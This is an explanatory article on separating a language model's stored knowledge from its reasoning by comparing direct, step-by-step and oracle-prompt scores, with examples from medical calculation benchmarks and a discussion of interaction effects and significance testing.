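# Comparing direct, step-by-step and oracle prompts to separate a language model's own ability from supplied knowledge

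## The three prompts and what each is meant to show

A language model's test score shows how many questions it answered correctly, but not why it got the others wrong. A model may fail a medical calculation because its training data lacked the formula, because it did not recall the formula, or because it made an arithmetic mistake. To separate these causes, evaluators put the same question to the same model in three ways. In a *direct run*, the model answers at once. In a *step-by-step run*, it writes out its reasoning before answering. In an *oracle run*, the prompt also contains correct background information, chosen by someone who knows the answer or its sources. Evaluators treat the differences between the three scores as evidence of what knowledge the model has stored, how well it reasons and what information it lacked.

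### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the prompt

A language model receives a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, one of them is added to the text, and the process repeats. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed while the model answers. *Parametric knowledge* is information stored in the weights during training, and *in-context knowledge* is information in the text the model is given.

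Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, write the difference as two formulas. Without documents, the answer is a = f(p, q), where q is the question, p is the instruction around it and f is the model, weights included. With documents L, it is a = f(p, q, L). A step-by-step run changes only p. An oracle run adds L. (In their own experiments a search system found the documents, so L could be wrong or irrelevant; an oracle run removes that risk.)

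For most models, nobody outside the developer can check whether a given fact was in the training text. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) avoids this problem by using nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is public. The researchers searched that text for the answers to a standard set of questions that people had typed into Google. With no reference material, a nanochat model of 1.9 billion weights gave the expected answer to 19.6% of the questions whose answers they found in the training text, and to 0.8% of those whose answers they did not find. So a correct answer without documents is fairly good evidence of parametric knowledge, at least in a small model and on questions that are hard to guess. But the model missed most of the questions even when the answers were found in its training text, so a wrong answer is not good evidence that the fact was absent from training.

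### One question, three prompts

The Cockcroft-Gault formula, which its two namesakes published in 1976, estimates creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys remove a waste product from the blood. *pyAKI* (2024), a description of software for classifying kidney injury, gives it with its units:

creatinine clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × serum creatinine in mg/dL)

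For a 60-year-old man who weighs 72 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, the formula gives 80 × 72 / (72 × 1.0) = 80 mL/min. For women, the result is multiplied by 0.85.

The direct prompt could read:

> A man is 60 years old and weighs 72 kg. His serum creatinine is 1.0 mg/dL. What is his creatinine clearance by the Cockcroft-Gault formula, in mL/min? Reply with the number only.

The step-by-step prompt keeps the facts and changes the instruction:

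> A man is 60 years old and weighs 72 kg. His serum creatinine is 1.0 mg/dL. What is his creatinine clearance by the Cockcroft-Gault formula, in mL/min? Work through the problem step by step, then give the number on the last line.

The oracle prompt supplies the formula:

> The Cockcroft-Gault formula for a man is: creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × serum creatinine in mg/dL). A man is 60 years old and weighs 72 kg. His serum creatinine is 1.0 mg/dL. What is his creatinine clearance, in mL/min? Work through the problem step by step, then give the number on the last line.

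If the direct run yields 80, the model seems to have the formula in its weights and to be able to recall and apply it without writing anything down. If the direct run fails but the step-by-step run succeeds, the weights apparently held the necessary knowledge, but the model needed to write out steps to recall the formula or do the arithmetic. If only the oracle run succeeds, the model seems to have lacked the formula. If even the oracle run fails, the failure is a *residual error*, which probably comes from how the model used the formula or from the question itself.

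Each of these readings can be wrong. In the example, the patient's weight and the constant in the denominator are both 72, so they cancel, and a model that remembered only "140 minus age" would also answer 80. For a 90 kg patient, the correct answer would be 100, but the incomplete formula would still give 80.

The step-by-step run also produces reasoning that a reader can check. *MedCalc-R1* (2026) includes a response from a model trained on medical calculations to a Cockcroft-Gault question about a 59-year-old woman. The response starts with the formula, lists her sex, age and creatinine, works out which body weight to use, and ends with 10 mL/min. If that result were wrong, a reader could look for the step that caused the error, which would not be possible with the number alone.

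The oracle prompt above ends with the same instruction as the step-by-step prompt. Supplying information and asking for reasoning are separate choices, and many oracle prompts combine them. For example, the template in *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) gives the formula, explains its terms and then adds "Let's think step by step". The score from such a run should be compared with the step-by-step score, because a comparison with a direct run would mix the effect of the formula with the effect of the reasoning. The labels used in papers don't reliably show which prompts ask for reasoning. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, calls the plain condition "vanilla", but its prompt includes an instruction to think step by step, so it counts as a step-by-step run here.

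### The comparison on a real test

MedCalc-Bench is a set of about a thousand such problems, covering 55 medical calculators. Each item pairs a patient note with a request for one value. For most of the equation-based calculators, an answer is marked correct if it is within 5% of the reference value, so for the man above, anything from 76 to 84 would pass. In *MedCalc-Bench*, Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on these problems. GPT-4, the best of them, scored 20.8% with a direct prompt and 37.9% with a step-by-step prompt. With a third prompt, which added one worked example for the same calculator, it scored 50.9%.

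The gaps differed by type of calculation. On physical measures such as heart-rhythm intervals, step-by-step reasoning added 36.7 points and the worked example a further 6.3. On diagnostic scores, reasoning added 8.3 points and the example a further 25. Khandekar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 already had knowledge of the physical formulas but insufficient knowledge of the diagnostic rules. The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker, because the 25-point gain amounts to only 15 of 60 questions, and a worked example shows the model a layout and a method as well as a rule.

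Krohn-Grimberghe came closer to a pure oracle run by adding the calculator's own formula and scoring rules to the end of the prompt. With this addition, the score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5% on a corrected version of the benchmark.

### Four reasons for a wrong answer

The weights may not contain the fact, perhaps because the training text lacked it or the model was too small to retain it. If so, asking the model to think harder will not produce an arbitrary constant such as the 72 in the Cockcroft-Gault formula.

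A model can also store a fact and fail to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the band Oasis, whose first concert took place at the Boardwalk club. A model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis first performed, but fail when asked which band gave its first concert at the Boardwalk. The correct answer shows that the model has stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues call storage *encoding* and retrieval *recall*, and they measure the two separately. An ordinary accuracy score cannot distinguish a failure of encoding from a failure of recall. An oracle run can't either, because a supplied formula helps both a model that never had it and a model that could not retrieve it.

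A model that recalls the right formula can still misapply it. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) sorts such failures in medical calculation into wrong values taken from the patient note, missed unit conversions, arithmetic errors and rounding errors. Krohn-Grimberghe describes a Cockcroft-Gault question about a 51-year-old man whose note contains two creatinine values, 1.0 from a clinic visit and 2.0 from an emergency admission six days later. The question called for the second value, but GLM-4.7 used the first, which doubled the result from about 30 to about 61 mL/min.

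The last possibility is that the model is right and the test is wrong, or that the question has no single answer. In the software behind MedCalc-Bench, Krohn-Grimberghe found a misspelt variable name, which meant that one risk score never included the points for liver disease. A model that added them correctly was marked wrong. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, flagged 16 of the 55 calculators for concerns about version, use or coefficients; current guidelines have replaced four of them, but the benchmark still counts the old result as correct. The problem also occurs outside medicine. When Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, checked by hand 150 trivia answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong, only 62% were real errors. The rest were correct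 answers worded differently, correct answers missing from the key, or questions that nobody could answer without knowing their date or source.

Real cases do not always fit just one of the four causes. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues show a Qwen2.5 model writing a short program to compute the clearance of a woman who weighs 61 kg. Without the formula in the prompt, the program still contained the Cockcroft-Gault equation, but it used her actual weight and returned 46.81, which the benchmark marked wrong. When the prompt supplied the formula text, her values and two lines of programming advice, the program used a lower "ideal" weight and returned 40.96, which passed. This looks like misapplication, since the equation was there both times, but the rule about which weight to use is also knowledge, and partly a convention. *pyAKI* notes that the formula may be inaccurate for some body weights, and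 its software adjusts the weight when it has the patient's height. The case could therefore fit any of the last three causes.

### How much the oracle gives away

"Correct background information" can mean anything from a small hint to nearly the whole answer, and an oracle score means little unless the reader knows which the model received. For the creatinine question, one could write at least four versions of this information.

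| Oracle information | For the creatinine question | Work left for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | "The estimate depends on age, weight and serum creatinine." | Recall the formula, insert the values, calculate |
| Document | A textbook page on kidney function with the formula somewhere in it | Find the formula, insert the values, calculate |
| Exact fact | The formula alone | Insert the values, calculate |
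| Intermediate conclusion | "The top line comes to 5,760 and the bottom line to 72." | One division |

Cues supply the least information. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model write concise hints that were relevant to a problem but did not reveal its answer, and inserted them into smaller models' failed attempts. They also inserted hints that belonged to other problems. These helped little, which shows that the gain from the relevant hints came from their content and not from the interruption.

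How much work a supplied document leaves for the model depends on the task. A model given a textbook page for a calculation still has to do the calculation. For a factual question, the right document usually contains the answer. Gu and colleagues, for instance, cut a window of about 200 words around the answer. A correct response in that case shows that the model can read, but it is not evidence about the model's reasoning.

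In *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?*, Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues (2026) used two levels of oracle prompt to find out where a model failed on ten hard support questions about JP1, a family of business software from Hitachi. The first prompt gave no help. The second included *oracle facts*, passages from the manuals such as a description of what a certain reporting command does. The third included *oracle conclusions*, such as which command to run and which three items in its output give the number of jobs that finished normally yesterday. If the facts raise the score, the model was failing to recall them unaided. If the conclusions raise it further, the model had the facts but could not reason from them. Any remaining errors come from writing the answer.

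An oracle conclusion of this kind nearly determines the reply. That is acceptable when testing only the last step. It becomes *leakage* when an evaluator means to supply missing knowledge but also reveals the answer or how to reach it.

### Where the three runs come from

In 2020, Roberts and colleagues introduced the term "closed-book question answering", borrowed from school examinations, for a model that must answer from its weights alone. *Open-book* answering allows reference material. Reading-comprehension tests already gave the model the passage containing the answer, called the "oracle context". Also in 2020, in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues supplied oracle passages to a language model without further training. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that in closed-book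 answering the model had difficulty both remembering details and answering the question once it had remembered them.

The step-by-step prompt comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). It puts a few worked examples before the question, each with the reasoning written out between its question and answer. Most of the arithmetic tests used eight examples. One test question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but wrote out the two steps and reached 9 when they included reasoning. On a set of school mathematics problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest models, while models with far fewer than 100 billion weights gained nothing from it at the time.

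Wei and colleagues also tried putting the reasoning after the answer, and scores fell to about the level of prompts with no reasoning. This suggests that the examples did more than activate relevant knowledge, since that effect should not depend on where the reasoning appears. The result fits the mechanism described earlier, in which a model can build on a written step only if the step is already in the text. This is also why a step-by-step run requires the reasoning to come before the answer.

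Many newer models have a built-in thinking mode that makes them reason at length before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. The direct run therefore requires turning this reasoning off, which Calderon and colleagues did by setting the models' thinking budget to zero.

### What depends on the diagnosis

Different causes of error need different fixes. Calderon and colleagues argue that facts missing from the weights call for larger models or broader training data, while facts a model has stored but cannot recall call for better training after pretraining. A developer can also connect the model to a search system without changing its weights, which is worthwhile if an oracle run shows that the model uses the right document well. If the model misapplies formulas it already has, more documents will not help much, and improving its reasoning or giving it a calculator is a better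 use of effort.

Tsunokake and colleagues trained a model further on the JP1 manuals. Afterwards, with no help in the prompt, it did as well as the original model did when given the relevant passages, so the training had worked. But it still answered only 39% of the support questions acceptably, because it could not draw the necessary conclusions. Without the oracle prompts, the obvious response to that score would have been to train on more manuals.

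Krohn-Grimberghe argues that low scores on MedCalc-Bench do not show that language models cannot do clinical calculation, since doctors also use a calculator instead of memorising the formulas. The best models on a public leaderboard scored about 35% at the time. On this view, the jump to 81.5% with the formula supplied shows that the low scores mostly measured memory for formulas. Evaluators call the work of getting a model to show what it can do *elicitation*, and supplying a formula is a simple form of it. Whether it is fair depends on how the model will be used. The score with the formula supplied is the relevant one for a hospital that builds the formulas into its software, but a patient who types a question into a chatbot has to rely on what the model can recall.

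## What differences between the runs can and cannot prove

The three runs differ in whether the model reasons in writing before answering (r) and whether the prompt contains oracle information (k). Let A(r, k) be accuracy, with each variable equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. The direct run measures A(0,0) and the step-by-step run measures A(1,0). An oracle run can measure either A(0,1) or A(1,1), so three runs cover only three of the four combinations.

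Papers often do not make clear which cell is missing. In their main text, for example, Tsunokake and colleagues define their three JP1 prompts by what they inserted and do not say whether the model reasoned before replying.

### A worked case

Suppose a model gets these scores on 100 questions:

| | No oracle information | With oracle information |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 40 | 60 |
| Reasoning on | 50 | 85 |

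If an evaluator turns on reasoning and then adds the information, the score goes from 40 to 50 to 85, so reasoning seems to add 10 points and knowledge 35. In the opposite order, the score goes from 40 to 60 to 85, so knowledge seems to add 20 points and reasoning 25. Both accounts add up to 45 points and fit all four scores.

They disagree because the two changes do more together than separately. The separate gains of 10 and 20 would predict a score of 70, but the model reaches 85. The extra 15 points are the *interaction*:

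A(1,1) − A(1,0) − A(0,1) + A(0,0) = 85 − 50 − 60 + 40 = 15

A positive interaction could arise if many questions need both a formula and a long calculation. Supplying the formula or letting the model write out steps then helps little unless both are done. A negative interaction could arise if reasoning and supplied information have the same effect. For example, if writing out steps helps the model recall the formula, supplying it as well adds little.

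An evaluator with only three runs cannot see any of this. If the oracle run included reasoning, the scores are 40, 50 and 85, and the evaluator will probably attribute 10 points to reasoning and 35 to knowledge. If it did not, the scores are 40, 50 and 60, and the evaluator attributes 20 points to knowledge and does not learn that the model can reach 85.

### Averaging over both orders

The order in which factors are changed also affects attribution in other fields. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021), an economics paper, shows that a standard formula for explaining a change by two factors assigns the whole interaction to one of them, depending on the order. *Concorde* (2025), a study of processor performance, describes a processor that slows down when its cache and its load queue (a buffer for memory reads) both shrink. Shrinking the load queue first has almost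 no effect, so the cache seems responsible for the slowdown. In the opposite order, the load queue seems responsible.

A common remedy is to average over the possible orders. In the worked case, reasoning gets (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5 points and knowledge gets (20 + 35) / 2 = 27.5, which again add up to 45. This average is the *Shapley value*, which game theory uses to divide a joint result among contributors. With two factors, each gets its separate effect plus half the interaction, here 10 + 7.5 and 20 + 7.5. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) gives the general rule that an interaction among k factors is divided into k equal parts.

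The case for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, which *Compositional RL* (2026) lists: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, a contributor that never changes the result gets nothing, and the shares add up when several games are combined. These conditions are reasonable for sharing credit, but they are not findings about a language model. Nothing in the model corresponds to the 7.5 points of interaction that the rule assigns to reasoning. Those points bring reasoning's share to 17.5, but turning on reasoning adds 10 points without the information and 25 with it. A company whose software already supplies the right documents should use the 25-point figure.

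An average can also hide effects that point in opposite directions, as *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a language-model agent: planning, tool use, memory, step-by-step reasoning and self-reflection. On questions that require combining several facts, the Shapley value of self-reflection, a weighted average of its effects across the combinations, was practically zero for a Llama model with 8 billion weights (+0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1). But adding self-reflection to an agent that had only tool use lowered its score from 0.233 to 0.193, averaged over ten repetitions.

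Interactions are sometimes small. A formula with no interaction terms accounted for 92% of the variation among Liu's 32 scores. An evaluator still has to run the combinations to learn how large the interactions are, because changing one thing at a time does not measure them. In *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), an audit of how models respond to people with different combinations of attributes, one version of the single-attribute method flagged hundreds of effects, but a direct test for interactions confirmed only 3% of them.

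### Four real scores, and the effect of the scale

Few studies fill all four cells. Two that do are KRUX, a framework for testing scientific problem-solving, and *Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which used 6,828 multiple-choice questions on subjects from biology to figurative language. For each question in the second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote short background statements, two helpful, two irrelevant and two misleading. The researchers then tested two models whose thinking mode can be switched on and off. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with no statements and with both helpful ones.

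| Model | Neither | Thinking only | Statements only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.4 | 96.2 | 90.6 | 96.9 | −3.5 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 70.1 | 83.1 | 80.7 | 91.6 | −2.1 |

Both interactions are negative, which suggests that thinking and background information partly replace each other. For Qwen, though, a *ceiling effect* is a simpler explanation, because it already scored 96.2% with thinking on and the statements could add at most 3.8 points. In simulations, *Robustness of statistical methods* found that as scores pile up at a ceiling or a floor, the measured difference between two groups shrinks towards zero and its confidence interval gets narrower. An evaluator can therefore get a seemingly precise estimate of no difference when a real one exists.

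Hunyuan had more room to improve, but whether the statements helped it more with thinking on or off depends on the unit. In percentage points, they helped less with thinking on (8.5) than with it off (10.6). But they removed a larger share of the errors made without them when thinking was on (50%) than when it was off (36%). The interaction is therefore negative by the first measure and positive by the second. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* describes the same problem in psychology experiments, where two factors can have purely additive effects on one scale and interact on another. According to *Behavioral measures of attention and cognitive control*, the problem affects interactions in which the lines on a graph do not cross. If information helps with thinking off and harms with thinking on, the interaction will remain under any change of scale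 that preserves the order of the scores.

Epidemiologists can also measure a risk as a difference or a ratio. Their reporting guideline, *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, cautions that neither choice points to a particular biological mechanism. Similarly, an interaction of 15 points, calculated from four scores, does not by itself show that the questions need both a formula and a long calculation. That explanation requires separate evidence.

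Guessing distorts differences at the other end of the scale. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a model guessing at random on questions with m options gets 1/m of them right. If a model can answer a share t of four-option questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is t + (1 − t)/4. Raising t by 20 percentage points then raises the expected score by only 15, or by 10 with two options. An evaluator can calculate t from the score only by assuming that the model guesses at random. In practice, a model may rule out some of the options, and oracle information can help it do so without supplying the knowledge the question was meant to test.

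### Counting questions gained and lost

Overall scores also hide what happened to individual questions. In the worked case, the oracle information raised the score from 40 to 60 with reasoning off. This could mean that the model gained 20 questions and lost none, but it could also mean this:

| | Correct with information | Wrong with information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without it | 30 | 10 | 40 |
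| Wrong without it | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Here the added text led the model to answer 30 more questions correctly, but it also got 10 wrong that it had answered correctly unaided. It was therefore able to answer 10 of the 40 questions it missed with the added text. The text may have distracted it on those 10, or its answers may vary from one attempt to the next.

McNemar's test checks whether such a gain could be due to chance. It ignores the 60 questions with the same result in both runs, since they do not favour either prompt. If the information made no difference, the other 40 should split about evenly into gains and losses. The test statistic measures how far the split is from even:

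(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10

If there were no real effect, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 10 or more about 0.2% of the time. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this form of the test to compare prompts on the same 164 programming problems. *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious form, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it and would give 9.0 here. When few questions change, an exact calculation is better. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a method fixes 8 of 20 problems and breaks 1. Accuracy rises by 35 points, but the exact probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance is about 4%.

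*Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) reports real counts of this kind. It examines why answers improve when a second model works on them, and varies what that model receives to measure each source of improvement. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, solving the question afresh gained 45 questions and lost 16, a net gain of 14.6 points that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The content of the first model's draft added another 4.5 points, but with 16 questions gained and 7 lost, that difference could well be due to chance.

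Zhao and colleagues also count the gains and losses from thinking without background statements. When thinking was turned on, Qwen's answers changed from wrong to right on 10.9% of the questions and from right to wrong on 1.1%. Hunyuan's changed from wrong to right on 20.5% and from right to wrong on 7.5%, or about 500 questions. Thinking was much less reliable for Hunyuan, although the net gains of 9.9 points for Qwen and 13.0 for Hunyuan look similar.

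### Repeated answers and standard errors

Some of those gains and losses come from chance. A model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, with or without the oracle information. Over many trials, the question will count as a gain 25% of the time and as a loss 25% of the time, even though the information has no effect. The solution is to ask each question several times in each run and compare the rates of correct answers.

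Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation *prediction noise* and distinguishes it from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating the questions reduces only prediction noise, but this was usually the larger of the two when Wang compared models on the same questions, so repetition helps a good deal. In Wang's example, two models score around 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the evaluator compares only their totals, the scores must differ by 11 points to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. Comparing them question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that comparing question by question typically required less than half as many questions as comparing totals.

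The usual measure of this uncertainty is the *standard error*, roughly how far a measured score tends to be from the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score p on n questions marked right or wrong. A score of 40% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.9 points. To compare two runs, Miller recommends calculating the difference in score on each question and taking the standard error of those differences. For the table of gains and losses above, this gives 6.0 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gain runs from about 8 to 32 points.

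An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines four noisy scores instead of two. If the four runs are about equally variable and equally correlated, its standard error is √2 times as large, and detecting it takes twice as many questions as detecting a simple difference of the same size. In the worked case, the standard error would be about 8.5 points, so the interaction of 15 points could not be distinguished from zero. Most tests with three or four runs on a hundred questions are too small to show whether reasoning and knowledge interact. Even detecting a single difference of 3 points takes about 1,000 questions in Miller's example.

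Related questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once the calculation allowed for the grouping. MedCalc-Bench has about a thousand problems but only 55 calculators, and a model that lacks one formula tends to fail every problem that needs it. When the oracle prompt supplies the formula, the effective number of independent tests may be closer to 55 than to 1,000.

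Published error bars are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation procedures are 40 to 60% too small. Making many comparisons also raises the risk of a false finding, so *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), which counts the questions that various methods fix and break relative to direct answers, applies a stricter significance threshold across its 36 comparisons per benchmark. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's method so that one test can compare three or more runs on the same questions.

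### Absent knowledge and unrecalled knowledge

Even with unlimited questions and no noise, an oracle run would still not separate failures of encoding from failures of recall.

A gain from step-by-step prompting is more informative about what the model already knew than a gain from an oracle prompt, because a step-by-step prompt adds no facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) uses a theorem from information theory to argue that further computation cannot increase the information a model already has about the right answer. If a model reliably gets a question right after reasoning, and guessing cannot explain it, the weights and the question together must have contained the information it needed. This argument does not apply to an oracle run, because an outside source can add information.

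A little algebra shows why the oracle run is ambiguous. Let e be the share of questions whose key fact is stored in the weights, c the chance that the model recalls a stored fact, and u the chance that it answers correctly once it has the fact. Leaving guessing aside:

- accuracy without the information = e × c × u
- accuracy with the information = u

Dividing one score by the other gives e × c. In the worked case with reasoning off, this is 40/60, or two thirds. The model may have stored every fact and recalled two thirds of them, or stored two thirds of the facts and recalled all of those. Either way the two scores would be the same, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

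Repeated attempts only partly show whether a model lacks the knowledge it needs. Lee and colleagues stopped models partway through their reasoning and let each continue eight times from the same point. If no continuation reached the right answer, they attributed the failure to missing knowledge. But a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail all eight about 43% of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore define missing knowledge as knowledge the model cannot reach in practice, whether or not its weights contain it.

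To separate e from c, an evaluator needs a probe that makes recall as easy as possible without supplying the fact. Calderon and colleagues use the Wikipedia passage that contains the fact, cut off just before the answer. The model either continues the passage or answers a question placed at its end, with thinking turned off so it cannot infer the answer from other facts. They count the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either task are correct. They then ask about the same fact without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions, and count it as known only if the model passes all four questions. If such a probe showed that the model in the worked case had stored 95% of the facts, its recall rate would be about 70%, and most of the facts it missed would be ones it had stored but failed to recall.

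Tsunokake and colleagues added two probes to check what the retrained model had learned from the manuals before looking at how it handled real support requests. They measured how well it predicted the text of the relevant manual passages, which indicates whether it had memorised them, and asked it short closed-book questions about the facts in those passages.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, since another prompt might still bring out the fact. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may miss some stored facts. A deeper problem is that the model may not have a single store of facts that every task can draw on. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested this idea on a model with 7 billion weights. If there were a single store, facts and tasks could each vary in difficulty, but the same facts would be hard in every task. Instead, the interaction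 between fact and task accounted for 23% of the variation in the final model. Evaluators who report that a model has stored a fact should therefore also say how they asked for it.

### Four assumptions behind an oracle gain

An evaluator has to make four assumptions to treat the gain from oracle information as a measure of how much missing knowledge lowers performance. Results from Zhao and colleagues, and from Lee and colleagues for the third assumption, show how each can fail.

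1. The information is sufficient. With thinking off, one of the two helpful statements raised Hunyuan's score by 11.5 points and the other by only 1.3. An evaluator who had used only the weaker statement would have concluded that the model lacked very little knowledge.

2. The information does not leak the answer. One question asks whether a sentence is an example of apostrophe or of paradox. The first helpful statement defines paradox, which is the correct answer, and the second defines apostrophe. A model that sees only the first could simply choose the option it mentions. If this pattern is common in the data, it might also explain why the second statement helped so little.

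3. The model uses the information. Lee and colleagues found that smaller models generally gained less from relevant hints, even though they were more often stuck for lack of knowledge. A small gain can therefore mean that the model already had the knowledge or that it could not use what it received, and in the latter case the oracle score is not an upper bound either.

4. Nothing else changed. The prompts must be equally well tuned, for example, and any extra text can have an effect of its own. With thinking off, two irrelevant statements of similar length raised Hunyuan's score by 2.9 points, more than a quarter of the gain from the two helpful ones. With thinking on, they lowered it by 0.6. If the runs with irrelevant statements serve as the baseline, the helpful ones are worth 7.7 points with thinking off and 9.1 with it on. The interaction in percentage points then changes from −2.1 to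 +1.4.

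## Plain answers against step-by-step answers

The simplest comparison leaves out oracle information. The evaluator asks the same questions with and without written reasoning, then subtracts the direct score from the step-by-step score to get A(1,0) − A(0,0). Recent models can solve multi-step problems without writing anything down, so the direct score can reflect reasoning as well as knowledge, and the difference can miss some of the model's reasoning.

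### Where written steps help

The broadest evidence on the size of the gain predates the common use of thinking modes. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched more than 4,600 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought (CoT) prompts with direct prompts on the same model and test, with 1,218 comparisons in total. If a paper tried several prompts of one kind, the researchers used the best one.

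Written reasoning raised scores by an average of 12.3 points on mathematics, 6.9 on logic and 14.2 on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, such as sorting words. In the remaining categories, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. Sprague and colleagues do not count this 0.7-point difference as a success for step-by-step prompting. Writing out steps takes more computation than answering directly, and a fair test would let the direct method use the same amount, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

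They then ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Reasoning raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and by up to 41.6 points on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. It made little or no difference on commonsense questions, such as where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day.

Reasoning also helped on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the gain seems to have come mostly from mathematics, even though most of the subjects are not mathematical. Sprague and colleagues split the questions by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Questions with the sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. The sign is a crude marker of mathematics, and it depends partly on what the model writes.

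A further experiment examined whether step-by-step answers help with planning a solution or with carrying it out. The researchers had models turn each problem into a formal plan, which for a word problem was a short Python program. The model then either answered directly from the plan or worked through it in writing. In a third version, ordinary software ran the plan. For many models and datasets, answering directly from the plan did not produce most of the gain seen with step-by-step answers. Working through the plan in writing did much better, and running it with software usually did best.

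The gain on these problems comes largely from carrying out steps and keeping track of the results. A model that fails a word problem in the direct run and solves it in the step-by-step run may have understood the problem both times. A Python interpreter can often produce the same gain more reliably, so calling the difference "reasoning" somewhat overstates it.

### Telling a reasoning model to reason

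None of those 14 models had a built-in thinking mode. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested models with and without one. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each question 25 times per prompt. One prompt told the model to answer directly without any explanation or thinking, another told it to think step by step, and a third gave no instruction about how to answer.

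The step-by-step instruction raised average accuracy over the direct prompt by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which has a thinking mode. The smallest gain among such models was 4.4 points, for GPT-4o-mini, and could have been due to chance. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini gained 2.9 points and o4-mini gained 3.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. The instruction made the reasoning models take 20 to 80% longer.

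o3-mini's thinking mode was probably active with both prompts. If so, the model reasoned step by step either way, and these small differences measure the effect of adding a sentence to the prompt, not how much reasoning helps the model.

When given no instructions, many of the older models wrote some reasoning before the answer. Compared with that default, the step-by-step instruction had little effect. Part of its gain over the direct prompt therefore came from the direct prompt preventing reasoning that the models would otherwise have done. An evaluator who wants to know what reasoning adds should compare with the direct prompt, but a company deciding whether to add "think step by step" to its prompts should compare with the default.

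The effect of step-by-step prompting also depends on how success is measured across the 25 repetitions. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average accuracy rose, but the share of questions it answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1 points on this stricter measure. Gemini's two scores can move in opposite directions because even occasional errors greatly lower the stricter one. A model that is right 99% of the time on a question has about a 78% chance of answering it correctly 25 times in a row, but at 95% the chance is only 28%. Reasoning can therefore make a model likely to answer many questions it almost always got wrong before, while making it slightly less reliable on some easy ones.

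### Treating the fast answer as knowledge

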